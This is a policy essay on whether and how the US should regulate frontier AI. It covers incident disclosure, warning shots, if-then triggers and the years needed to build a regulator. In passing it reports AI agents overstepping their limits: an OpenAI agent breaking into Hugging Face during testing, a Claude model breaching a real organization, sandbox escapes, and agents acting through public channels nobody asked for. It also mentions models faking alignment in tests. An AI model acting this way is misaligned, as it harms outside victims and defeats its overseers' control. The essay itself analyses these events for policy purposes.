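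Waiting produces evidence at both disclosure rates, but at very different speeds. At 10% disclosure, it would take nine years without a reported near miss to be as reassuring as one such year at 90%. Someone who argues that several years without a disaster would show the danger to be small should therefore want companies to report their near misses, since that is the quickest way to prove them right.

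The real situation is worse than the example, because nobody knows the disclosure rate. Some incidents did become public in 2026. Five publicly reported near misses in a year would be about what one would expect if 50 occurred and 10% were disclosed, or if five or six occurred and 90% were.

Trends are hard to read for the same reason. If companies went from disclosing 10% of incidents to disclosing 90%, the number of reported cases would rise ninefold without any change in the agents. A similar effect probably explains part of last summer's cluster of cases, because Anthropic searched its old test runs only after OpenAI's announcement. The published cases aren't enough to tell whether the increase came from more capable agents or from people looking harder. A legal duty to report, with a fixed definition of an incident, would at least make the counts comparable from year to year.

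A duty to report would not by itself bring disclosure to the example's 90%, because companies can report only what they notice. OpenAI and Anthropic were both slow to notice their own agents' break-ins. To get near that rate, the law would also have to make developers check what their agents had been doing.

### Three objections

**Companies disclosed a lot in 2026 without a federal law requiring it.** This complicates Casper and colleagues' argument. Nobody forced OpenAI to let METR's investigators in or Anthropic to search its records, yet by the end of August the public had detailed accounts of both.

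But these disclosures began when one victim, Hugging Face, noticed the attack and announced it. OpenAI's account came next, then Anthropic's. If Hugging Face had been as unaware as the victims Anthropic contacted, the public might have learned much less. OpenAI also limited what METR could examine.

Companies may also become less forthcoming. If the government relies on liability, as several members of the administration would prefer, each disclosed escape could lead to a lawsuit, which could give companies a reason not to look for escapes. Lawsuits can also force companies to release internal documents, as they did with tobacco companies, but usually only after someone has been hurt and has worked out whom to sue. Liability works better with mandatory reporting than alone.

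**Researchers outside government find evidence too.** They don't need a regulator to test a product that anyone can buy. But a company's terms of service may forbid methods they need, such as tricking a model past its safeguards, so the 2025 article calls for legal protection for these researchers. To study an unreleased model, they need the company's permission.

Outsiders also bring evidence to federal agencies that ask for it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information concerning AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. That is encouraging if the fear is that officials would hear only from industry. But the study counted references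 to sources, and nobody outside a company can cite an incident that the company has not disclosed.

**Process rules may lead to substantive rules, or to paperwork.** Casper and colleagues answer that if reports lead to stricter rules, it will be because the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. Hiscott argues that lawmakers would still have to pass those rules separately.

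This is a fair answer to someone who fears a gradual slide. It is less convincing about the bills now in Congress, because the leading ones contain both kinds of rule from the start. Even Anthropic's draft bill combines them. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would require developers to test models and report major incidents, and would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model only if the model threatened, in the near future, to cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The draft requires far more evidence for a halt than for a report, a distinction that Casper and colleagues recommend. A company that distrusts regulators may still doubt that Congress would keep the higher threshold.

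Reporting is more likely to fail by becoming a formality. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that governments introduced technology assessments and environmental impact assessments hoping to make better decisions in advance, but that these often became mere procedural requirements. The same could happen to AI safety reports if companies wrote them for their lawyers and officials filed them unread. Casper and colleagues propose letting courts compare different developers' documents, which would give companies a reason to take them seriously. Incident reports are probably less vulnerable than safety plans, because a report of a break-in contains dates, systems and victims that somebody can check.

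## Would a warning accident bring regulation in time?

Companies can hide a near miss more easily than a large accident. Before July, some AI security experts thought only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would make governments act, according to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). Three Mile Island is the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted in 1979, which frightened the country without clearly harming anyone's health.

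If a warning accident happens and Congress responds quickly and sensibly, the country will have lost little by waiting. Waiting fails if the first big accident is catastrophic, if people misread it, or if AI improves faster than Congress responds.

### Warning shots and fire alarms

A warning shot is an incident that reveals a larger danger while doing limited harm itself. AI researchers use "fire alarm" to mean a signal that makes it socially acceptable for everyone to act, whether or not they learn anything new from it. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an undated explainer, gives an AI that tries to break out of a laboratory as a typical warning shot. Its example of a fire alarm is an AI that wins gold at the International Math Olympiad, provided people had agreed beforehand that this meant human-level AI was close. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025, but there was no such agreement,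 so the scores did not act as a fire alarm.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicted that none ever would. His argument, in Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), goes roughly like this:

1. When a danger is ambiguous, people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish.
2. A fire alarm removes this fear, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does.
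3. Any sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close will be open to dispute until AGI exists.
4. So people who wait for an alarm will wait until it is too late.

The evidence for the first step is a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room while students answered a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it.

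For the third step, Yudkowsky pointed out that even inventors misjudge their own fields. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Milestones are also easy to explain away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly concluded that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent researchers, who had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

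MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes the view that people who don't act on ambiguous signs usually do "not act at all until after it's essentially over."

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, replied that even real fire alarms don't work like this. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. She thinks societies usually respond to danger through a slow build-up of evidence and discussion, helped by a few people who risk embarrassment by speaking early, and that fear of looking silly slows this process but doesn't stop it. Grace admitted that the process was not obviously good enough for AI. She also suggested that alarms help by giving cautious people something objective to point to, so they don't have to defend their own judgment.

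Events so far in 2026 fit Grace's account better. On September 9, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives." *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that within days the chief executives of both companies had called for a slower pace. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) reports that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were also working on a bipartisan safety bill, and that Semafor's sources called Coxon's resignation a large part of the reason. The resignation seems to have influenced those senators more than the break-in at Hugging Face did.

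Yudkowsky was right that the signs would stay open to dispute. Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in the same month. But Yudkowsky was writing mainly about when researchers should start work on safety. A legislature can pass a law without everyone agreeing, and an accident with victims may win votes that a mathematics medal would not.

### What an accident needs in order to change the law

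An accident usually changes policy only if several things happen:

1. Someone notices it.
2. Investigators trace it to the right cause.
3. Enough people see it as a sign of a larger problem and not as a freak event.
4. Somebody has a proposal ready.
5. Enough time remains to pass the proposal and carry it out before something worse happens.

American drug law met all of these conditions twice. In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The product killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The company had not tested it for safety, and no law required it to. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir," which implied it contained alcohol, and it did not.

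Doctors noticed the deaths within weeks, and chemists at the American Medical Association identified the poison. Since 1933, Senator Royal Copeland had been trying to replace the weak 1906 drug law. President Roosevelt signed the new law in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. It required companies to give the FDA evidence that a drug was safe before selling it.

That law protected Americans from the next disaster. A German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and it caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children around the world. Doctors took about four years to link the defects to the drug. The United States had only a small number of cases because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, found the safety data inadequate and held up the American application. The *Washington Post* published her story in July 1962, and President Kennedy signed a stricter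 drug law that October.

The 1962 law also shows that what Congress passes after an accident depends heavily on which proposal is ready. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because he thought its prices were too high. Congress dropped his ideas about prices but kept his requirement that companies prove their drugs work. Thalidomide worked as a sedative but was not safe, so the law's best-known requirement had little to do with the accident that got it passed, although Congress also strengthened the safety rules.

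These cases are good evidence for people who want to wait, since both times Congress acted within months. But a poisonous drug harms only the people who take it and, in the case of thalidomide, their children. Once the FDA found the bottles, the deaths stopped. Waiting for an accident is much riskier if the accident might spread or be irreversible. These cases are also famous because reform followed, and warnings that led to nothing are easy to forget.

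At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there made the same mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and they closed another valve in time. In 1978, an engineer at the company that designed both reactors wrote memos urging it to give plants better instructions, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

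Having a regulator does not guarantee that anyone will understand a near miss. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission knew about the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse and didn't raise the alarm. But having a regulator did matter after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because the NRC could use its existing powers to order better training, clearer instruments and more inspectors. A presidential commission reported within seven months, and the industry set up its own inspection body before the end of the year. For drugs, by contrast, Congress had to act before the FDA could demand proof of safety.

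### The months since July

The July breach met the first condition partly by luck. Hugging Face had AI agents monitoring for intruders, and a few of them raised the alarm. According to Saunders, in *AIPolitics 25*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, was puzzled that the intruder was looking only at cybersecurity data, because a human thief would want something to sell. Finding the right culprit then depended on OpenAI, because Hugging Face had called the FBI but had not identified whose agent it was. Saunders points out that OpenAI could in principle have kept quiet and left the break-in to look like the work of an unknown attacker.

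People disagreed about what the breach meant. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, thought the model "was doing what it was asked." Redwood Research replied that the benchmark's public instructions ruled out solving a task by some unrelated route. Those instructions make Stamos's reading harder to defend, but they don't settle the question, because OpenAI has not published the instructions it actually gave the model.

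The political response was quick, though little of it was binding. Most of the dates come from the September roundup; Lau, Frame and colleagues' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026); and the policy blog essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?*. Axios reported the Senate investigation.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Legal force so far |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | Senator Mark Warner introduces a bill on testing models before release | None; not passed |
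| July 23 | Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | None; not passed |
| August 3 | Leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee and 15 Republican state attorneys general write to OpenAI | A request for a briefing and a demand to preserve records |
| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation of OpenAI | Can gather evidence but not make rules |
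| September | Republican senators block attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills | None |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Voluntary |
| October 4 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Studies and recommends |
| November 3 | Democrats win both houses of Congress | They take control in January |

Washington already had several proposals. Warner introduced his bill on the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, so he had almost certainly drafted it before he knew. Four days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the administration was considering an independent body to vet AI models, similar to the one that oversees stockbrokers. The FRONTIER Act also already existed.

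Washington has not agreed on how to regulate AI. By the time of the sulfanilamide deaths, Copeland's bill had been through four years of argument and bargaining, and Roosevelt had asked Congress for a stronger drug law in 1935. Kennedy asked for one in March 1962, months before the Kelsey story appeared. Trump, by contrast, opposes new regulation, and the AI bills are at most a few months old and differ on basic points. McDaniel (2026) wrote in September, in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, that lawmakers were more willing to regulate, but the path "may not be a quick one."

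California's experience supports this explanation. In September, Governor Newsom signed two laws that set up a state system for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors. Legislators had been working on both since 2025. Because the bills were ready and the governor was willing to sign them, they became law within two months of the breach, although they might have passed even without it.

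Voters want the government to act on AI. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, and AP reports that the public overwhelmingly wants the government to make human control of AI a priority. More than half of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. That question combined two issues, however, and a politician could satisfy many of those voters by lowering their electricity bills. The only AI-related bill to pass the Senate since the election is about data centers.

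Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. Democrats are also divided, and some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

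Five months without a federal law therefore doesn't show that the warning failed. Congress took about eight months to pass a drug law in 1937 and 1938, and the same pace would produce an AI law around late March 2027. But the drug laws gave more power to an agency that already had inspectors and chemists. If Congress passes an AI law in March, the government will still have to hire most of the people needed to carry it out.

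### Did the response go to the wrong danger?

Some people who worry about loss of control feared over the summer that Congress would regulate hacking and ignore the larger problem. For a while they seemed to be right. In April, Anthropic had alarmed officials with Mythos, a model very good at finding security holes. The administration responded with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for security holes that AI discovers, which it announced on July 14, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. CAISI's voluntary testing agreements concentrated on cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, and biological and chemical weapons, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. When the OpenAI news came, officials already had a way to think of it as a hacking problem.

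That changed in September, when, according to Lau and colleagues, public debate moved from cybersecurity to loss of human control after Coxon's resignation and more reports of agents breaking into outside systems. In the autumn, officials put loss of control into the Accord's terms, the task force's research requests and NIST's guidance on incidents. The claim was fair in August but is much weaker now, although none of these documents has the force of law.

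A cybersecurity response also does some good, since better sandboxes and closer monitoring would have made the July breach less likely. But it would do much less about the visa applications or the false murder tip, because the agents involved don't seem to have needed any hacking skill. They used channels open to the public in ways nobody had asked for. A rule that applies only to models good at hacking could miss that behavior altogether.

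The blog post *What Makes a Warning Shot?* asks why the July incident got so much attention when earlier ones did not. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a Chinese spying campaign in which Claude did most of the work. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. Anthropic mentioned Mythos's escape from a sandbox in a 244-page document. The post argues that an incident becomes a warning shot partly because people present it as one. In July the companies involved said publicly that the incident mattered, whereas the details of the Mexican case came from lesser-known security firms.

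This is plausible but incomplete. Anthropic did publicize the Chinese campaign, which made front pages, and Congress held one hearing and moved on. The Chinese and Mexican attacks were misuse that people intended, so they didn't raise the question of what an AI system might do by itself. In the Mythos case, the closest parallel, a simulated user had told the model to escape. The July breach had an innocent victim that went public and no human attacker to blame, and it came after several other warnings. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Fortune that the breach might not prompt regulation by itself but that there had now been "several things that have been wake-up moments."

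Interpretation still matters, and at present the companies do most of it. An OpenAI employee told TIME, in remarks Saunders quotes, that the breach felt like a big warning shot to outsiders, but that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while." People who see small escapes every month may stop treating them as warnings, as engineers did with faults on the space shuttle. An official who rated incidents on a published scale would give lawmakers something like Grace's objective evidence. The official might rate them badly, as the NRC's silence over Davis-Besse shows, but others could at least dispute the rating.

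### Triggers set in advance

Lawmakers could set triggers in advance instead of waiting for an accident and then arguing over what it means. A trigger is a condition that brings a stated government action into force when it is met. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the best-known version, the "if-then commitment," and explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must either have certain protections in place or delay the model. His main example is a model that could talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer would have to prevent users from getting that advice and terrorists from stealing the model. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes six capabilities that might serve as triggers.

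This could be a good compromise because the two sides can sign the same document without agreeing on when dangerous AI will arrive. Someone who thinks it is close expects the protections to come into force soon, while someone who thinks it is decades away expects to pay for little except testing. Karnofsky wanted companies to experiment first and thought regulators might be able to write binding versions "as soon as two or so years from now," which would be about now.

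He also warned that tests can miss a capability that a user later brings out with better prompts or tools, so he recommended setting the trigger to go off early, when a model is getting close. He thought the approach suited dangers that arrive as a few distinct catastrophes much better than dangers that build up through many small incidents. So far, the incidents of 2026 look more like the second kind.

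A trigger for regulating loss of control could be based on incidents instead of capabilities. Suppose Congress had passed a law in 2025 under which, if any developer's AI agent broke into an outside system without instructions, all frontier developers would have to report such incidents and admit outside auditors. A sceptic who thought such a break-in would never happen would have had little reason to object. The law's requirements would have been in force by the end of July 2026.

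However, the condition had come true in April, when a Claude model first broke into a real organization's systems during a test. Nobody knew until Anthropic searched its records in July. Without someone whose job is to look for such events, a trigger depends on the company noticing the event and admitting it, even though the company has the most to lose if the trigger is pulled.

The same difficulty arises in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024), which called on countries to agree to stop training more dangerous models once AI came too close to escaping control. Government AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain, China and elsewhere would judge how close was too close. The American institute is now CAISI, which has no permanent head. One reader complained that leaving this judgment to the institutes put off the crucial details. Another asked whether the plan was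 to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop when you get there."

The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members launched in November, plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what went wrong. That is better than nothing, but a caucus has no power to demand a company's logs.

The other main objection is that people renegotiate a trigger as it gets close. Karnofsky drew partly on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the version he described in 2024, the company promised to pause deployment and development as needed if its safety measures fell behind its models. Anthropic replaced the policy on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

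Anthropic's reason was that if one company stops and its rivals don't, the rivals take the lead, and they may be less careful. Karnofsky had suggested that early commitments include an "escape clause" for this situation. He expected regulation to replace voluntary promises eventually, because companies would not resist large commercial opportunities for long. He has since joined Anthropic and is married to its president, so he isn't a neutral judge of its policy, but his 2024 argument predicted the problem well. A promise that lapses when competitors get close offers little protection in a race between several companies.

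*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people listing warning signs in 2020 that should halt AI development would probably have included an AI that appeared to deceive its developers or to fake agreement with their aims. Models have since done something like this in tests, and companies have not stopped. The post recommends that companies act as though they had promised in 2020 to stop if these signs appeared.

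Nobody committed to triggers in advance, and it is easy to choose them after seeing what happened. Some early triggers would also have been mistakes. If lawmakers in 2019 had used the warnings about GPT-2 as their threshold, they would have restricted a model that turned out to be fairly harmless. It is sensible to change a trigger because people have learned something, but changing it because compliance is about to become burdensome defeats the purpose. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which reason is behind a change.

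Writing a trigger into law would help, though Congress also revises its commitments. In 2011 it passed a law that would automatically cut federal spending if a special committee failed to agree on savings. The committee failed, and Congress delayed the cuts for two months, let them begin in March 2013, and loosened the spending limits in several later laws. Each change required a public vote and the president's signature, whereas Anthropic could change its policy without anyone else's approval.

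## How long does it take to build a regulator?

A trigger or a new law does little unless somebody can act on it. Lead time is the time from the decision to create a regulator to the day it can do its job. Building a federal regulator usually involves seven stages: passing a statute, appropriating money, appointing a head, hiring staff, writing rules, defending the rules in court, and bringing a first case against a company. Some stages can overlap. For example, an agency can hire staff while it drafts rules.

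The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is a useful benchmark because Congress created it in a hurry after the 2008 financial crisis. The Treasury proposed it in June 2009, and President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act establishing it in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later and announced its first enforcement action, against Capital One, in July 2012, 37 months after the proposal.

An AI regulator would probably take longer to build than the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did. The bureau took over existing consumer laws and some of the staff who had enforced them, and it gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so it did not have to wait for Congress to appropriate any.

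### Passing the law and getting the money

Dodd-Frank took 13 months to pass under a president who had asked for it and whose party controlled both houses. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved Representative Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, which would give the government much more power, moved more slowly. In late August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a September markup, when a committee amends a bill and votes on it. If the bills lapse in January, their sponsors can reuse the text.

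Even after a statute authorizes spending, an office usually can't spend anything until Congress passes an appropriation. The current stopgap funding runs out on December 11. Negotiators had reached no agreement by late November, and the top Democratic appropriator in the Senate wanted another stopgap into early 2027, according to *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. Stopgaps generally hold agencies to the previous year's spending and bar new programs, so a regulator that Congress created in February might have to wait for a full-year budget.

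Even a signed appropriation doesn't release the money at once. According to a NIST chart, the institute drafts a spending plan, the Commerce Department and the White House budget office review it, and Congress approves it. Trump signed the 2026 appropriation in January, but in mid-June *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) listed the institute's spending plan for that year as still under review in the executive branch. NIST could presumably keep paying its existing staff during the review, but a new office would still have to hire its staff.

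### Finding a head and hiring the staff

Senate Republicans blocked the CFPB's first nominee for director, Richard Cordray. Obama appointed him during a recess in January 2012, and the Senate confirmed him in July 2013, three years after the law creating the bureau passed. Until his recess appointment, the bureau could not supervise payday lenders or many other companies that weren't banks.

CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, went nearly 22 months without a permanent director before Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*).

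CAISI's director doesn't need the Senate's approval, so a president can fill or empty the job within days, but it has still been hard to fill. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, in April 2026 but replaced him with Chris Fall before Burns had finished the paperwork. Fall resigned on July 20 after three months, the department confirmed to Mills. He was the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher at the center, left at around the same time. The head of NIST has doubled as acting director since Fall resigned, according to AP.

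NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts CAISI's base funding at $11 million but doesn't list the center's current staff, only 93 posts across all of NIST's AI work. It requests another $16 million for the center, which would pay for 34 new posts along with computing, contracts and equipment. If the base funding pays for posts at the same rate, CAISI has about 23. That is only a rough guess, but it is probably closer to the center's actual size than 93 is.

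Most of the new technical posts would pay $143,913 or $169,279 a year, and leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times as much. NIST budgets for only 25 full-time workers in the first year because it expects the 34 posts to be vacant a quarter of the time on average. It planned to use the money to double the center's published evaluations of frontier models from four to eight in 2027, but the center has since stopped publishing.

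CISA's recent experience suggests that a three-month wait for each post is optimistic. The agency lost about 1,000 people in the first months of Trump's second term. In June the Homeland Security Secretary said it probably needed about 600 more, and that hiring them could take a year. By September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. CISA has waived its usual hiring limits, and the White House says the agency has added more than 200 people. An AI regulator would need far fewer people, but they would be harder to find, and many would also need clearances.

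Britain built a testing office faster. It announced an AI taskforce in April 2023, and by May 2024 the taskforce's successor, AISI, had more than 30 technical staff and had published tests of five models. AISI had strong support from the prime minister and could pay well, and its budget today is about eight times CAISI's. Its example shows how quickly a rich country can build a good testing office, but AISI has no power over companies, and a regulator would also have to write rules.

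### Writing rules and defending them

Most federal agencies make rules through notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposal, collects comments from the public, and publishes a final rule that takes them into account. People harmed by the rule can then sue, and a court can strike it down as "arbitrary" or "capricious," among other grounds.

The most detailed measurements come from workplace safety. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. In GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the average standard took 93 months, or nearly eight years, from the first public sign of work to the final rule. The fastest took 15 months and the slowest about 19 years. On average, the last 39 months came after OSHA published its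 proposal, so more than half the time went on gathering evidence and drafting.

OSHA is unusually slow to issue standards. Courts demand stronger evidence from it than from most other agencies, and officials told GAO that shifting priorities had pulled staff away from unfinished standards. *GAO Chief*, an article in the trade magazine EHS Today, reports that OSHA takes 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency and two to five times as long as other rulemaking agencies. That implies about five years for environmental standards and one and a half to four years for the others.

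These averages also leave out rules that agencies never finished. After several fatal explosions, the government's chemical accident investigators urged OSHA in 2006 to write a rule on combustible dust. Two years later, 14 workers died in a sugar refinery explosion in Georgia. OSHA still had no rule nearly six years after the warning, according to testimony to the Senate HELP Committee. OSHA dropped the project in 2017.

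Congress can speed up rulemaking. Statutes or courts had set timetables for nine of the 58 OSHA standards, and those nine took 55 months on average. For at least three of them, Congress had also excused the agency from some of the usual steps. But a deadline alone is often not enough. Dodd-Frank set deadlines for hundreds of financial rules, and by the law's third anniversary regulators had missed about three in five of the deadlines that had passed, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

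OSHA had a more effective shortcut in its first two years, when Congress let it adopt standards that industry bodies had already agreed on, without asking for comments. GAO found that OSHA's rules still drew on about 200 of those standards, most of which had never changed despite decades of new machinery. An AI regulator couldn't copy this today because hardly any agreed standards exist for containing AI agents.

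Agencies can also bypass the usual process with emergency rules, but these often fail in court. As of a 2012 GAO report, OSHA had issued none since 1983 because it found the legally required evidence too hard to assemble. In November 2021, it issued an emergency rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested for COVID-19, and the Supreme Court blocked it ten weeks later. Lawsuits can also threaten the agency itself. The Supreme Court ruled on challenges to the CFPB's structure in 2020 and its funding in 2024. The agency lost the first case in part but kept operating.

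### The FRONTIER Act's 180 days

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days from the law's passage to write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, create a licensing system for private auditors with conflict-of-interest rules, and set up a confidential channel for incident reports.

The bill creates the office in one line of its definitions section. It authorizes no money for the office, gives it no special power to hire experts, and gives it only a narrow power to charge fees. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office, the June draft that preceded the bill would have given the office's duties to CAISI, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and permission to pay technical experts above the normal federal scale.

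The deadline is almost certainly unrealistic. OSHA, which already had staff and money, took 15 months to issue its fastest standard in three decades. The Under Secretary would have to find an office and employees first, and the work of CAISI, which the bill never mentions, would not automatically carry over.

Congress often fills such gaps before a bill passes, and sponsors can argue that even a missed deadline makes officials work faster. But there would be no licensed auditors until the office issued its first licences, a more severe version of the shortage NetChoice complained about in Illinois. Delays at the office could put the largest companies in breach of the law or, more likely, leave the audit duty unenforced.

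### Can the government just move fast in an emergency?

People who want to wait can point out that the federal government sometimes moves much faster than OSHA. After the September 11 attacks, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration in November 2001, and within a year the agency had hired more than 40,000 airport screeners. The cost of one recruitment contract rose from $104 million to more than $700 million. The government can move this fast when money hardly matters and recruits need only a few weeks of training.

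Operation Warp Speed is the more impressive case. The administration announced it in May 2020, and by December the FDA had authorized two vaccines, including Moderna's, which the program had paid for. But the government already had most of what it needed. Its scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years, and an office for buying emergency medicines had existed since 2006. The FDA had held the power to authorize products in an emergency since 2004, and it had reviewers who knew how to judge a vaccine trial. Warp Speed is therefore good evidence that a government can move quickly when it has competent agencies to fund, but weak evidence that it can do so without them.

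The June 2026 intervention against Anthropic is closer to the AI question. As Klonick recounts, the administration used export controls to force the company to withdraw its most advanced models from public use. They stayed offline for nearly three weeks. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. No agency had a mandate to decide whether a model was safe enough to release.

Export controls exist to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers. The Commerce Department can impose them quickly because Congress exempted them from notice-and-comment rulemaking and most ordinary judicial review. A model on the public internet has users in nearly every country, and a company that can't reliably identify which users a control covers may have to withdraw the model from everyone.

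In June the government stopped a dangerous model with a law that Congress had written for other purposes. This seriously weakens the claim that the United States can't stop such a model without a new regulator. No regulator that goes through notice and comment could act as quickly.

The government's expertise was in a worse state. A June 26 letter from the office of Sen. Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, cites reports that officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing its test results. Trump's June 2 order had told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities, and let the NSA's director decide when to share results with developers and researchers. Budd valued the NSA's skills but asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside it and publish where possible. So the administration was restricting its main civilian testers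 in the same month that it took its most drastic action against an AI company. The officials involved may have had excellent classified evidence, but outsiders can't check it.

The tool is also poorly suited to loss of control. It governs who may have access to a model, but the July breach began in OpenAI's own testing. One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose release the government had asked OpenAI to delay. Delaying a release gives officials more time to examine a model, but it doesn't contain the agents a company runs in the meantime.

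Klonick also reports the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that export controls already work as a "de facto kill switch" with serious due-process problems. A company facing an ordinary regulator can usually read the standard in advance, see at least some of the evidence and appeal to a court. Under export controls it may have little chance to do any of this, and the public may have no way to tell whether a decision was made for safety or political reasons.

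Procedure matters less when a model is about to cause a disaster, and an AI regulator would probably need an emergency power too. But it could publish the conditions for using that power in advance, and it would have its own testers to judge whether a model met them. Klonick adds that governments find it hard to abandon a regulatory tool, and gives website cookie notices as an example. Export controls could become the permanent system for frontier models simply because officials used them first. Her point is also a reason not to name an office hastily and give it the wrong powers.

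### A range, and what an early designation would save

The table adds up the stages for an AI regulator that writes binding rules. The figures are estimates in months, based on the cases above. Money, leadership and hiring share a row because they overlap.

| Stage | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a statute | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Get money, a head and the first staff | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Write the main rules | 9 | 24 | 47 |
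| Wait for lawsuits | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Bring the first enforcement case | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 27 | 60 | 113 |

The timeline in the fast column is shorter than the CFPB's and requires Congress to waive the usual comment period. The timeline in the slow column would occur only if nearly everything went wrong. A reasonable range for building a regulator is three to six years.

Some duties could take effect much sooner. California's frontier law took effect about three months after Newsom signed it, because the main duties were in the statute and didn't have to wait for an agency's rules. Congress could also write incident reporting duties directly into a statute, but it couldn't do this as easily with audits.

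An early designation, if it came with money, would shorten two of the stages. The office would already have a head and staff, which saves up to 12 months in the middle column. It could also do in advance much of the work that comes before a proposed rule. That work took 54 of OSHA's 93 months, and the same share of the 24 months in the middle column is about 14. Together, these savings of about 26 months would cut five years to a little under three. Mine safety regulators told GAO that they draw on what inspectors learn from visiting every mine at least twice a year. An office that had read two years of incident reports would have a similar advantage.

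Naming a regulator early would not speed up Congress, though a president could name the office by order and let it work while Congress debated. Naming it early might help a little in court, where a fuller record makes a rule easier to defend.

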